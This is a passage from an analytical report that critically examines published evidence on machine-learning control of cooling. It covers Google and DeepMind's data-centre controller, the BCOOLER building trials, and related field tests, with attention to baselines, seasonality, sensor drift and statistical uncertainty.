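| At least one full cycle after the change | September 2017 to July 2018, slightly less than a year |
| Adjustment for load | Partial, because kW/ton divides by the cooling delivered |
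| Adjustment for weather | Not mentioned |
| A record of equipment changes and other unusual events | Not mentioned |
| A description of the baseline model and how well it fits | Not given |
| Uncertainty (optional in LBNL's list) | A shaded band on the graph, without a definition |

Dividing by the cooling delivered only partly corrects for load because efficiency changes with load. Luo and colleagues found this when they compared one chiller with two.

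EVO published its principles two months after Google's announcement, which was a blog post, not a report a contractor submits to get paid. Google may have made all these adjustments internally, but the announcement does not disclose enough for an outside reviewer to follow the calculation, as the principles also call for.

### A twelve-month average for a system only months old

DeepMind's copy of the announcement includes a text description of the graph. One axis shows "Improvement vs historical performance", where lower is better, and a green line labelled "Trailing twelve-month AI performance" falls steadily from about −12 to about −29.

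A trailing twelve-month figure normally averages the latest twelve months and moves forward a month at a time. This accounts for the seasons because every average includes one summer and one winter. But the line begins when direct control had only just started, so there were not yet twelve months of it to average. Gamble and Gao did not explain what data filled the rest of the twelve-month window.

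Google may have included months from before the launch in the twelve-month average. Each new month would then replace the same month a year earlier and move the average by a twelfth of the difference between them. The line improves by 17 points in about ten months, or 1.7 points a month, so each new month would have been about 20 points better than the one it replaced. That could happen without any learning. For example, the plants might already have been 12 per cent better than the baseline before the launch, perhaps because operators were following recommendations. If direct control immediately raised this to 32 per cent and kept it there, the average would climb from 12 to about 29 per cent over ten months.

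Alternatively, Google may have averaged only the months under direct control. The caption supports this, since it describes the 12 per cent as the improvement at "the initial launch of autonomous control". The software must then have improved a lot, because the later months had to raise an average that included the weak early ones. If the running average rose in a straight line from 12 per cent after one month to 29 per cent after eleven, the eleventh month's saving was about 46 per cent. It would be odd for Google to announce 30 per cent if the latest monthly figure was 46.

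The same line therefore fits both a controller that never improved and one that improved very fast. A plot of each month's saving would show which is closer to the truth.

The shaded band does not help much because its label, "variance band", could mean the spread between sites, the spread between days or the uncertainty of the average.

### 68 million new training examples

A second line on the graph shows the number of training examples, which rises from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao used the graph to support their claim that "these systems get better over time with more data".

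They did not define a training example, and the obvious definition, one per five-minute snapshot, does not fit. A plant would supply only about 86,000 of those in ten months, so adding 68 million would take nearly 800 plants. Google's efficiency page listed 14 or 15 campuses in 2018. (This arithmetic and the estimates in the next two paragraphs are not Google's.)

Faster sampling could explain part of the gap. Google was already calculating PUE every 30 seconds in 2014. At that rate, supplying the new examples would take almost 80 plants. A campus can contain several buildings, and Google's labels for individual facilities had reached "Data Center BW" by early 2016, which is the 75th label if they run like spreadsheet columns. So 30-second data from every Google facility might produce about the right number of examples, although according to the announcement, direct control was in place at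 only "multiple" data centres.

Alternatively, Google may have counted each snapshot many times. BCOOLER, the controller for commercial buildings, had ten networks that each made 25 predictions. If the data centre system was similar and Google counted each prediction from each network as a separate example, each snapshot would count 250 times, and about three plants would be enough.

The examples could have come from as few as three plants or from every facility Google owned, so their number is a poor guide to how much the software had to learn from. If most were near-copies taken 30 seconds apart, they would add much less information than the same number of varied examples.

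### Whether more data made the controller better

Savings and training examples both rose over the same ten months, and more data probably helped. BCOOLER's models improved once they could learn from periods when BCOOLER was in control, and the data centre controller had few records of its own control at first. But the rise in savings has several other possible explanations, since anything else that grew over those months would also correlate with it.

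The period covers a whole winter, when outdoor air can do much of the chillers' work and there may be more to gain from good settings. The operator Dan Fuenffinger gave the software's use of winter conditions as his example of what it had learned. The season could also distort the comparison if Google used a yearly average as its baseline. If cooling under the old rules used 0.30 kW/ton from May to October and 0.10 from November to April, the yearly average would be 0.20. The average from September to May would be 0.167, an apparent saving of 17 per cent with no change of controller. By the end of July the average would be 0.191, and the false saving would be 5 per cent.

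Season therefore explains the middle of the line better than its end, because the line kept improving into the summer, when a purely seasonal gain should have faded. The line also began with an improvement in September, a month that would have looked 50 per cent worse than the yearly average in this example. So Google probably allowed for season in some way, although the announcement does not mention it.

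Engineers who run a new controller for nine months usually fix its faults. Luo and colleagues improved their models by removing inputs and changing which data they trained on, neither of which required a larger dataset. Gamble and Gao did not say whether they made similar changes to their software between September and July.

The same model could save more if operators widened its narrow operating range. Gamble and Gao wrote about widening the range in future, but did not say that it had stayed fixed until then.

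**More sites.** If Google added data centres during the period, the average could rise because the new sites had more room for improvement.

A fair test would alternate the September 2017 networks with the July 2018 networks on the same plant, under the same limits, so that any difference in energy use would come from the retraining. Google has not reported such a test.

Fuenffinger also argued that "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," although engineers do improve rules. According to Google, its fleet's twelve-month PUE fell from 1.21 in the third quarter of 2008 to 1.12 at the end of 2012, before Gao published his model. Overhead therefore fell by more than 40 per cent, even though Google began counting natural gas and office electricity as overhead in 2011. In its notes from those years, Google credited tuning, refitted cooling systems, milder weather and buildings filling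 up with servers. Any later controller would look good against a baseline from before that work. The fleet figure then stayed at 1.12 until late 2017, so background improvement is a weaker explanation for the savings if the baseline was recent.

### Why 30 per cent is not a step down from 40

The 30 per cent saving from direct control is smaller than the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy announced in 2016. Direct control's narrower operating range might explain the difference, but the two results differ in too many other ways to be sure. The 40 per cent came from switching recommendations on and off at one site, while the 30 per cent is an average over months at several sites, measured against past performance.

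The baselines may also have differed. Suppose a plant originally used 100 units of cooling energy and the recommendations reduced this to 60. If the 30 per cent saving reported in 2018 was measured against the original level, the plant used 70 units under direct control, more than it did with the recommendations. If the saving was measured against the level with recommendations, the plant used 42 units, 58 per cent less than it did originally. The phrase "before AI control" could describe either baseline, because operators were still in control while they followed the recommendations.

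### Google's fleet PUE since 2013

Google's quarterly PUE figures for its large data centres are the longest public record of their efficiency. The twelve-month figures below are from the end of each year.

| Year | Twelve-month PUE | Lowest and highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.12 | 1.11–1.14 |
| 2014 | 1.12 | 1.11–1.13 |
| 2015 | 1.12 | 1.11–1.14 |
| 2016 | 1.12 | 1.11–1.14 |
| 2017 | 1.11 | 1.10–1.13 |
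| 2018 | 1.11 | 1.10–1.13 |
| 2019 | 1.10 | 1.09–1.13 |
| 2020 | 1.10 | 1.09–1.13 |
| 2021 | 1.10 | 1.09–1.12 |
| 2022 | 1.10 | 1.08–1.12 |
| 2023 | 1.10 | 1.08–1.12 |
| 2024 | 1.09 | 1.08–1.11 |
| 2025 | 1.09 | 1.08–1.11 |
| 2026, first entry | 1.09 | 1.08 |

The series here starts in 2013 because Google changed its formula that year to count more of each site as overhead, including substations, water treatment, cafeterias and gyms.

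The twelve-month PUE had been 1.12 for five years and fell to 1.11 in the last quarter of 2017, just after direct control began. That timing suggests the controller may have helped, but quarterly PUE was already 0.01 lower than a year earlier in the second quarter of 2017, before the launch. In the second quarter of 2018, with direct control running, it was 0.01 higher than a year earlier.

The expected effect on PUE is also about as small as the rounding in Google's figures. In the 2016 test, cooling made up about 37.5 per cent of the overhead. If that share applied to the whole fleet, a 30 per cent cut in cooling energy everywhere would lower a PUE of 1.12 by 0.0135. If the controller ran a third of the fleet, the reduction would be 0.0045. Google rounds to the nearest 0.01, so a reported drop from 1.12 to 1.11 could represent a true change anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02.

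Google's figures for individual campuses are more relevant to the question. Thirteen campuses have twelve-month figures for the third quarters of both 2017 and 2018, and the later figure covers most of the period in the graph. PUE fell by 0.01 at five of them, stayed the same at six and rose at two. This pattern is roughly consistent with the controller running at a handful of campuses, but ordinary variation could also produce it.

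The only clue to a location comes from Structured Cabling News, which placed one of the AI-controlled plants in the Midwest. Google then listed two facilities in that region, both in Council Bluffs, Iowa. PUE rose from 1.11 to 1.14 at one and stayed at 1.10 at the other, which does not strengthen the case that the controller saved energy. It could still have done so, since it may have run in only one building, and a PUE for the whole facility also changes with server load and construction.

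New campuses make Google's later efficiency figures harder to interpret. Google listed 14 campuses when direct control began and 35 in its first entry for 2026. A new campus can start with a PUE far above the average, like the one in the Netherlands, which had a quarterly PUE of 1.22 when Google first listed it in early 2017 and 1.10 three months later. Others are very efficient from their first listing, like the campus in Lancaster, Ohio, at 1.04. New buildings alone could have lowered the fleet's PUE from 1.12 to 1.09, or learned control could have contributed substantially.

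### Where the system runs now

Google has never published a list of the data centres under direct control, and the 2018 announcement says only that there were "multiple". In February 2020, Google looked back on its efficiency work in a post titled *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, which SiliconANGLE's *Google* (2020) attributes to Urs Hölzle, then head of engineering for Google Cloud. The post dates the use of machine learning to "automatically optimize cooling" to 2014. This is too early for automatic control, because in 2014 the neural network only gave engineers estimates.

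Google's main efficiency pages from 2026 do not mention the controller. The PUE page gives figures for the fleet but does not attribute them to machine learning. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, attributes avoided emissions to better hardware, software and computing efficiency, and clean energy purchases. Brandt also lists AI products that save energy for other people, such as Nest thermostats, but does not mention AI control of Google's own cooling. The highlights page of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) does not mention it either.

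This silence is only weak evidence that Google stopped using the system, because a company may have little reason to advertise a routine tool. But it leaves Data Centre Magazine's claim that the networks run across the whole fleet unsupported. Even if direct control had covered every Google data centre in 2018, Google would have had to extend it to many new ones since. Brandt reports that the company's electricity demand grew by 37 per cent in 2025 alone.

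## Controlled trials in two commercial buildings

The most thoroughly documented tests of this kind of controller took place in ordinary buildings. Luo and colleagues ran BCOOLER, which is closely related to Google's data centre controller, at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. At each site, BCOOLER alternated with Trane's rule-based control on the same chiller plant for three months. BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based control at the university and about 13 per cent less at the commercial building.

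The team published much more about these trials than Google had about its data centres, including its method for comparing the controllers, a breakdown of savings by weather and load, and a chart of how often each controller stayed within its limits.

### Alternating days

The university's plant cooled several campus buildings, and the other plant served a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both trials took place in the shoulder season, between the hot and cold parts of the year. A chart from one of them covers 19 July to 1 November 2021.

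The two controllers alternated daily, so they ran in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran the plant on each day of the week once a fortnight, as long as the trial was not interrupted. At least one trial paused in August, which may have upset this balance slightly.

Alternating between the two controllers also reduces the bias from changes in how people use a building. If a shop closes halfway through the trial, both controllers have days before and after the closure. In a before-and-after comparison, the whole drop in cooling would appear to come from the new controller. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, describes such comparisons as often unreliable, especially when a building's operation changes for unrelated reasons.

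A stricter method from Berkeley's Center for the Built Environment assigns the controller for each period at random, within blocks that keep conditions balanced. The test runs until the results meet preset criteria, and the analyst then reports the saving with an uncertainty range. Luo and colleagues used a fixed order, so anything that repeated every two days could have favoured one controller. Few things in a building follow a two-day cycle, so the fixed order probably introduced little bias.

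Carry-over from one day to the next is a bigger concern. The team left out the two hours after each handover, or about 8 per cent of the record. Two hours is enough for pumps and water flows to settle, but walls and floors hold heat for longer. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on tests in real buildings and describes how this can distort a result. A new controller can let a building's structure cool down in winter or warm up in summer, leaving the old controller to bring it back to temperature. These effects last a few days at most, so they matter little when one controller runs for a month, but daily alternation can repeat them at every handover.

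### Matching the weather and the load

Alternating the controllers by day does not guarantee equal conditions, so Luo and colleagues also sorted the hours into ranges of outdoor temperature and building load. They compared the controllers only within the same range, then averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each range.

This corrects for differences in the weather and load under which each controller runs. Suppose each runs for 100 hours. By chance, BCOOLER runs during 60 cool hours with a light load and 40 warm hours with a heavy load, while the rule-based controller runs during 40 cool hours and 60 warm ones.

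| Conditions | Power under the rules | Power under BCOOLER | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, light load | 200 kW | 160 kW | 20% |
| Warm, heavy load | 800 kW | 768 kW | 4% |

BCOOLER averages 403 kW over all its hours and the rules average 560 kW. Most of this 28 per cent difference is due to the weather. Within the two weather ranges, BCOOLER saves 20 and 4 per cent. Each range accounts for half of the total time, so the weighted average saving is 12 per cent.

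Even 12 per cent overstates the energy saved. If both controllers had spent equal time in each range, the rules would have averaged 500 kW and BCOOLER 464 kW, a saving of about 7 per cent. The average of the percentages is higher because the largest percentage saving came when the plant used the least power.

Percentage savings in the real trials were also larger at low load. Luo and colleagues wrote that they averaged the "performance difference", which could mean percentages or kilowatts, though their chart of savings by range uses percentages. If the headline figures of 9 and 13 per cent are averages of those percentages, the plants' total energy use probably fell by less.

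Matching on load also reduces the carry-over problem. If BCOOLER left extra heat in the building, the load would be higher when the rules were used the next day, and the analysis would compare those hours with BCOOLER's hours at the same high load. This would largely remove the effect of the postponed work from the result, but also the effect of any real change in the amount of cooling, such as waste from overcooling the building.

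### How certain the savings are

The savings were published without margins of error. *Quantitative Methods for Comparing Different HVAC Control Schemes* (Aswani, Krioukov and colleagues, 2012) proposed measures for testing whether a difference between two controllers is statistically significant despite changes in weather and occupancy. Khabbazi and colleagues found confidence intervals in only 9 per cent of the papers they examined.

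A rough calculation gives an idea of the likely margin. Hours within the same day resemble one another, so the day is the sensible unit, and three months of alternation gives each controller about 45 days. If daily energy use still had a standard deviation of 10 per cent after matching, the standard error of the saving would be

10 × √(2/45) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

The 95 per cent intervals would then be about 5 to 13 per cent for the university and 9 to 17 per cent for the commercial building. Both savings would be clearly above zero, but the difference between the two sites could be due to chance. With a daily standard deviation of 20 per cent, the university's interval would widen to about 1 to 17 per cent.

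The design compares well with other work in the field. Khabbazi and colleagues recommend measuring a baseline, controlling a whole building or a large, well-insulated part of one, and testing for at least seven days and ideally a month. They judged that 71 per cent of the papers they reviewed used methods that could give unreliable estimates. The tests in commercial buildings that passed their checks saved an average of 15 per cent of energy, weighted by duration. The savings of 9 and 13 per cent here are below that average, which makes them easier to believe.

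One weakness is that the meters covered the chiller plant but not the fans that blow air over the cold-water coils elsewhere in the building. BCOOLER was designed to minimise only the plant's energy use, and warmer water can make those fans use more energy.

*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) uses a simulation of a two-zone building in winter to show how measuring only part of a system can misstate the saving. A new controller ran only one zone and cut that zone's heating cost by $1.83, or 18 per cent. Because the zone was cooler, it drew heat from the other one, whose heating cost rose by $1.21. The building as a whole saved $0.62, or about 1.5 per cent. BCOOLER ran the whole chiller plant, so it did not have this particular problem, but the fans would have to be metered to find out whether they used more energy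 and offset part of the saving.

The rules were a stronger baseline than usual because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for AI control. Luo and colleagues argued that BCOOLER would probably save more against an average plant. That is likely, but some of the saving would come from the tuning. If tuning saved 10 per cent and BCOOLER then saved 9 per cent of the remainder, the total saving would be about 18 per cent, with more than half coming from tuning, which does not require a neural network.

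### Smaller savings in hot weather and at high load

BCOOLER saved the most energy compared with the rules in cool weather and at low load. It still saved energy in hot weather and at high load, but less. Luo and colleagues suggested that equipment running close to full capacity leaves the software fewer choices. For example, a plant that needs all three of its chillers at full power cannot save energy by switching one off.

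The saving over a full year therefore depends on the climate. Luo and colleagues were confident that BCOOLER would work all year because the trials covered a range of weather. But a site with long, hot summers would spend more hours in the conditions where BCOOLER saved least, and the trials did not cover a full winter. An analyst could reweight the breakdown by temperature and load to match a typical year, at least for the conditions that occurred in the trials.

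At one site, the cumulative saving grew as the trial went on. Luo and colleagues gave three possible reasons: better models from more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. It is similarly unclear why the savings in Google's 2018 record grew.

The trial records could help separate these explanations by showing BCOOLER's savings in August and October at the same temperature and load. If the savings were equal, the weather explains the rise, but if they were larger in October, the models or the fixes must have contributed. The team did not publish this comparison.

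They also did not test the parts of the controller separately, because each version would have had to run long enough to cover a variety of conditions. The 9 and 13 per cent savings therefore measure the combined effect of everything involved, including the neural networks, hand-written rules for the number of chillers, and months of attention from engineers.

### How often the plant broke its limits

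Software can enforce BCOOLER's 59 action constraints with certainty, so never violating them shows only that the program worked as designed. The test of the networks' predictions is whether BCOOLER also met the 24 observation constraints.

In the one trial for which Luo and colleagues charted the results, BCOOLER stayed within the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller on the same plant. This is good evidence that, in everyday operation, BCOOLER did not save energy by breaking the constraints much more often.

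A compliance rate does not show how serious the violations were. If a controller meets a limit 99 per cent of the time over 45 days, the reading is outside the limit for about 11 hours. That could be hundreds of violations of a few minutes each, which shoppers would hardly notice, or a single severe one lasting all night.

Removing BCOOLER from control after serious violations may also have made its record look better, because the plant then recovered under the rule-based controller. If the team treated removals like planned handovers and excluded the next two hours, the worst of the aftermath counted against neither controller. The team did not report how it treated these periods, how many removals there were, or how far the readings exceeded the limits.

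Each removal was also an unplanned test of the failover. A record of the cause and the plant's recovery time for each one would have been more useful evidence about safety than the average violation rate.

One of the constraints, a temperature limit that depended on six other quantities, had this form:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

The formula seems to set an upper limit on t₁ that varies with the weather. If o₁ is the outdoor temperature, the limit on the water temperature falls linearly from l₁ to h₁ as the outdoor temperature rises from l₂ to h₂. The formula then adds a tolerance of 3 degrees and caps the result at h₃. For example, with l₁ = 48, h₁ = 42, l₂ = 60, h₂ = 80 and h₃ = 50, the water could reach 50°F on a 60°F day, 48°F on a 70°F day and 45°F on an 80°F day.

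Changing one value in a formula like this can make it conflict with another constraint. For example, if someone set the cap to 39°F at a plant whose chillers could not go below 40°F, no setting would be acceptable. When conflicts did leave BCOOLER with no permitted action, the engineers traced the cause by checking which constraints had eliminated the last candidate actions.

The team inferred from the constraint results that the occupants were as comfortable as before, but did not report room temperatures or the number of complaints, either of which would have tested this more directly.

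### Testing a model without a simulator

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plants, so they had to judge new models using recorded data. Because the rules had kept many settings almost constant, a model could predict the recorded data well without using those settings. The team therefore relied on its checks of how a model's predictions changed when one setting changed. It called these unit tests, after the automatic checks programmers run on small parts of a program.

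Engineers estimated the expected effects partly from past data collected under similar conditions. For example, to estimate the effect of the number of chillers, they compared the power use of one chiller with that of two at different loads, during periods when the wet-bulb temperature was 55 to 60°F.

The combined score that mainly decided whether to deploy a model was an average error, so lower is better:

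score = average over relationships of [ average over moments of |predicted change − expected change| / norm ]

The norm put the relationships on a common scale. For most relationships, it was the standard deviation of the expected trend. For energy, the team chose a constant by hand because weather caused most of the variation in energy use.

A good average can hide a serious fault. If a model scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 2.0 on four relationships, where lower is better, it averages 0.6 and ranks above a model that scores 0.7 on all four. It would do so even if the 2.0 were for the temperature of the water supply.

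The team also tested only a few dozen of the 300 possible relationships between the 12 settings and 25 predictions. Many of the others are probably negligible, but someone has to identify which ones. Each test changed one setting, while BCOOLER could change several at once. Where the old rules had never varied a setting, the expected effect had to come from engineering judgement, so the tests could not reveal a mistake that the engineers shared.

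The published evidence does not show that a better score led to larger savings or fewer violations, because the team never ran two models side by side for long enough. Luo and colleagues also do not say whether each day's retrained model had to reach a minimum score before it controlled the plant.

A simulator would have allowed much broader testing, including faults too risky to create in a real building. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes one that several of the same researchers later built. It reproduced the load at which running two chillers at a real facility becomes more efficient than running one, and it can add sensor noise and drift. But each simulated five-minute step took about 10 seconds to compute, so a simulated year would take about 12 days. Chervonyi and colleagues called their accuracy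 checks "not exhaustive" and left the link to a real plant for future work.

### A chiller set to 47°F under a 45°F limit

Luo and colleagues compared pairs of temperature sensors and found that the sensors drift over time. Each chiller has a sensor at its outlet, and all the outlets feed a common pipe with a main supply sensor. When only one chiller is running, its outlet sensor and the main sensor measure nearly the same water, so a graph of one reading against the other should be a straight diagonal line. Some readings were off the line, and on one graph they jumped after someone recalibrated the chiller sensors.

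BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F because the chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. At a setting of 45°F, the main sensor would have read 43°F, so the chiller would have been cooling the water more than necessary if the main sensor was right. The two readings alone can't establish which sensor was wrong, so they leave the true water temperature uncertain.

| Accurate sensor | True temperature with the chiller set to 45°F | True temperature with the chiller set to 47°F | Effect of the 47°F setting |
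|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 43°F | 45°F | Saves energy within the limit |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F | Breaks the limit by 2°F |
| Neither; each is 1°F out | 44°F | 46°F | Breaks the limit by 1°F |

If the main sensor is the faulty one, the trial records a saving and no violation even though the plant is supplying water that is too warm. Extra days of testing would not reveal the error because both controllers depend on the same sensor.

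With only one chiller running, the main sensor read 2°F lower than the chiller's sensor, which suggests that at least one of them was faulty. The main sensor should have read the same or a little higher, because water can warm up slightly in the pipe after it leaves the chiller.

Running each of the three chillers alone for a while would help identify the faulty sensor. If all three chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the main one, the main sensor is probably wrong, but if only one does, the fault is probably in that chiller's sensor. The team already had graphs of this kind, but they do not mention such a check when they describe the 47°F setting. A reference thermometer in the common pipe would be more conclusive.

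Even if the main sensor was right, the saving did not require machine learning. A technician could have recalibrated the chiller's sensor so that the rules also produced water at 45°F, which would have removed part of BCOOLER's advantage.

BCOOLER's networks would also have been slow to adjust to the repair, because after 40 days of training data from BCOOLER's own operation, one day of new readings would be only about 2 per cent of the total. But if the setting were still 47°F, the error would be visible, because the main sensor would read 47°F and the automatic check could return the plant to rule-based control.

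Slow drift in the main sensor is more dangerous because nothing looks unusual on any single day. If the sensor drifted down by 0.1°F a week, it would read 2°F low after 20 weeks, and the retrained models would gradually raise the chiller's setting to match. An alarm that tracked the gap between the two sensors could catch this without identifying which one was wrong.

### What applies to Google's data centres

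The problems found in these trials apply to data centres more readily than the percentage savings do. The building and data centre controllers both learn from plant records, so a model can learn to ignore a setting that fixed rules have kept constant. Sensors also drift in data centres. Google may have found and solved these problems at its own sites, but it has not published tests that show this.

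The savings are harder to transfer between settings. Evans and Gao reported a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy in 2016, three to four times the savings in the commercial trials. Google's data centres may have had weaker existing rules, or a climate that left more room for improvement. Their steadier load makes prediction easier but also helps engineers write good fixed rules, so its overall effect on the savings is unclear. The 2016 figure might also have been smaller if Google had matched its comparisons for weather and load, as Luo and colleagues did.

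Saving 9 to 13 per cent of cooling energy would make little difference at an efficient data centre. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, where cooling uses 4.5 units of energy for every 100 units of computing, it would lower PUE by 0.004 to 0.006. Gao measured a similar reduction in 2014 after staff raised the water temperature.

The safety results are the findings that apply least to data centres. Luo and colleagues could accept small violations, such as an hour of slightly warm water in a shopping centre, because these usually caused only some discomfort. A server hall can overheat within minutes if cooling stops. The trials compared violation rates in normal operation, and the team did not report any deliberate tests with a failed pump, a frozen sensor or a broken network link.

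Rawat describes the trials as "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout". They also lasted only three months, which is too short to show how the controller performs through a full year of weather, or as wear and scale build-up reduce a chiller's efficiency over months or years.

Luo and colleagues found that no standard algorithm worked without major changes, most of which depended on specialist knowledge of cooling plants. They wrote that the engineering needed at each new site would have to be greatly reduced for large-scale use. They made some progress towards this between the two trials, as a checklist of data faults from the first site made the checks at the second much quicker.

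## Comparable field tests and simulators from Google and other operators

In 2018 a separate team at Google Research tested a learned controller in a working data centre and described the method and costs in a conference paper. The controller adjusted the fans and water valves of the air handlers on a server floor, whereas DeepMind's ran the plant that chills the water.

### Three hours of random changes on a live floor

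The floor had many dozens of air handlers, and Lazic and colleagues controlled the fan speed and valve opening on each. They wanted to keep the cold-aisle temperature and the difference in air pressure between the hot and cold aisles at set targets while using as little fan power and water as possible. The controller could not change the server load or the temperature of the incoming water.

A linear model predicted the next sensor readings as a weighted sum of recent ones:

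x(t) = A₁x(t−1) + … + A₅x(t−5) + B₁u(t−1) + … + B₅u(t−5) + C d(t−1)

Here x stands for the temperatures and pressures, u for the fan and valve settings, and d for the server load and incoming water temperature. Each step lasts 30 seconds, so the model uses data from the previous two and a half minutes. The team assumed that each reading depends only on nearby sensors and air handlers, and that equipment in matching positions behaves alike. This greatly reduced the number of weights to learn.

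At first the model predicted that nothing would change. To train it, the team varied every fan and valve at random, in small steps, for three hours. They based the range for each setting on past operation and capped the size of each step to limit wear on the equipment. If a fan's range were 30 to 80 per cent, for example, a random step from 78 to 82 per cent would stop at 80.

After training, the controller planned a series of future settings every 30 seconds, applied the first, and then planned again from the new readings. Each plan minimised this cost:

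cost = Σ q (reading − target)² + Σ r (setting − minimum setting)²

The first sum penalises missing the targets and the second penalises using fan power and water, with q and r setting their relative importance. Frequent replanning limits the harm from a wrong prediction, because the controller runs for only 30 seconds before it measures the result and plans again.

### Why a week of records was worth less than three hours

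The team trained the same kind of model on three sets of data and let each version control the floor's cooling for about a day. The "exploration" version learned from the three hours of random changes. The "historical" version learned from a week of records from the existing controllers, 56 times as much data. The "no-exploration" version learned from three hours in which the software always applied the settings it currently rated best.

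Water temperature and server load varied from day to day, so Lazic and colleagues compared costs under similar conditions. The costs are in the units of the cost function, and lower is better.

| Incoming water | Server load | Exploration | Historical | No exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 84.3 | 94.4 | 99.6 |
| Above 20.5°C | Up to 70% | 85.8 | 93.8 | 112.7 |
| Up to 20.5°C | Above 70% | 142.4 | 149.4 | 178.2 |
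| Above 20.5°C | Above 70% | 144.6 | 148.9 | 182.1 |
| All | All | 110.2 | 117.9 | 140.4 |

The exploration version was the cheapest in every row. It was 3 to 11 per cent cheaper than the historical version, a small enough gap that a second day of testing might have changed it. The historical version also missed its targets more often.

According to the team, the model learned little from the week of records because the existing controllers kept the air leaving each handler a fixed amount warmer than the incoming water. A model could therefore predict the air temperature by adding a constant to the water temperature, without learning what the fans and valves do. Luo and colleagues found the same fault in BCOOLER's early models.

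The no-exploration version shows that a controller's own data can also be misleading. If its first model wrongly predicts that high fan speeds are necessary, the controller keeps the fans running fast and never collects the readings that would correct the mistake.

### Savings against the existing controllers

The team then gave the exploration version the same kind of air-temperature target that the existing controllers used, and compared one day of its operation with a week under those controllers. The average cost was 18 per cent lower, at 116.7 compared with 142.2.

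The monetary saving was only 6 per cent. The cost function squares each setting, which makes planning easier but does not match how fans and water are billed. When the controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly, the saving rose to 9.3 per cent. Lazic and colleagues attributed this potential saving partly to coordinating the air handlers and partly to running at slightly higher temperatures and pressures. An operator could have obtained some of the saving from higher temperatures and pressures by changing a target on the old system.

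The learned controller did best under heavy load. With warmer water and a heavy load, its cost was 31 per cent lower than the existing controllers', but with cooler water and a light load it was 12 per cent higher. BCOOLER, by contrast, saved most at low load. The two systems control different equipment, and the air handlers under the existing controllers may have worked against one another more when the load was heavy.

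These figures cover the air handlers' power and water, so they exclude the chillers and any change in the servers' fan energy. They also leave out about a quarter of the readings, because the team compared costs only when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. This makes the cost comparison fairer but removes the readings that matter most for safety. The paper graphs how far the readings strayed from their targets but gives no count of how often they crossed a limit. The old controllers held the temperature closer to its target than the new one did. The paper does not describe a fallback or a test with a failed fan or valve.

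Lazic and colleagues acknowledged that measuring the savings precisely would require longer experiments. The speed of learning is the more convincing result, since setting up the controls for a new floor normally takes weeks.

### What the reviewers asked

The conference published three anonymous reviews of the paper by Lazic and colleagues. One reviewer pointed out that the incoming water's temperature differed across the three tests and asked how much this mattered. About 75 per cent of the no-exploration version's readings came from periods with the warmer water, compared with 38 per cent for the exploration version.

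The published costs allow a partial check. If the no-exploration version had faced the same mix of conditions as the exploration version, its average cost would have been about 137 instead of 140.4. The exploration version's cost would still have been about 20 per cent lower, so the difference in water temperature explains little of the gap. Water temperature mattered more under the existing controllers, where costs were 10 to 13 per cent higher with warmer water at a similar load.

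The same reviewer asked how often sensors failed and how closely neighbouring sensors agreed, but the published paper gives no failure rate. The controller used the median of each local group of sensors, which protects against isolated faults. In a group of five, two sensors can fail and the median will still lie within the range of the other three. The median does not help if most of the group drifts in the same direction.

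The reviewer also asked whether anyone watched the temperature at critical points during the random changes, or whether the limits on the settings were the only protection. The paper mentions only the limits, which restrict the fans and valves. A hall can still overheat at a permitted fan speed if the load rises.

Another reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's work, or an explanation of why one was impossible. Lazic and colleagues called the two approaches complementary, because one sets water temperatures and the other decides how to use the water. They expected further savings from controlling both together. They credited DeepMind with Gao's 2014 white paper, not the 2016 or 2018 system. Two controllers that each save 10 per cent may save much less than 20 per cent together, so a useful experiment would run the plant controller alone, the floor controller alone, both and neither.

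### Training on records alone in a Chinese data centre

Field trials are a small part of research on machine-learning control of cooling. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the longer trials, in which a controller ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China, which served a large video-sharing website.

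Their controller learned only from records, 20 months of them for one room and 15 for the other. These records had the same weakness as Google's historical data, because the old controllers had kept the settings within a narrow range. The team tried to make up for it by building knowledge of the room into the model. A network linked each sensor to the cooling units that affect it. The model also had to predict changes both forwards and backwards in time, and training penalised it when the two predictions did not cancel out:

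f(state now, action) = −g(next state, action)

Here f is the predicted change from the present state to the next, and g is the predicted change back. This rules out some models that fit the records but describe the room's behaviour inconsistently. The controller favoured settings with good predicted results but penalised those that departed from the recorded settings.

Before the software took over, the team inspected its proposed settings without applying them. The operator then let it control 4 cooling units in each room, while conventional local controllers ran the rest, and later expanded its control to 6 units and finally to all 10 or 11.

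The reported saving of 14 to 21 per cent is a reduction in the ratio of these cooling units' energy use to that of the servers. In one room, the units used about 4.4 per cent as much energy as the servers under the old controllers and 3.4 per cent in the best test of the new one. In the other, the ratio fell from 6.0 to 4.9 per cent. Each room therefore saved roughly 1 kWh for every 100 kWh its servers used, which would lower PUE by about 0.01 if nothing else changed.

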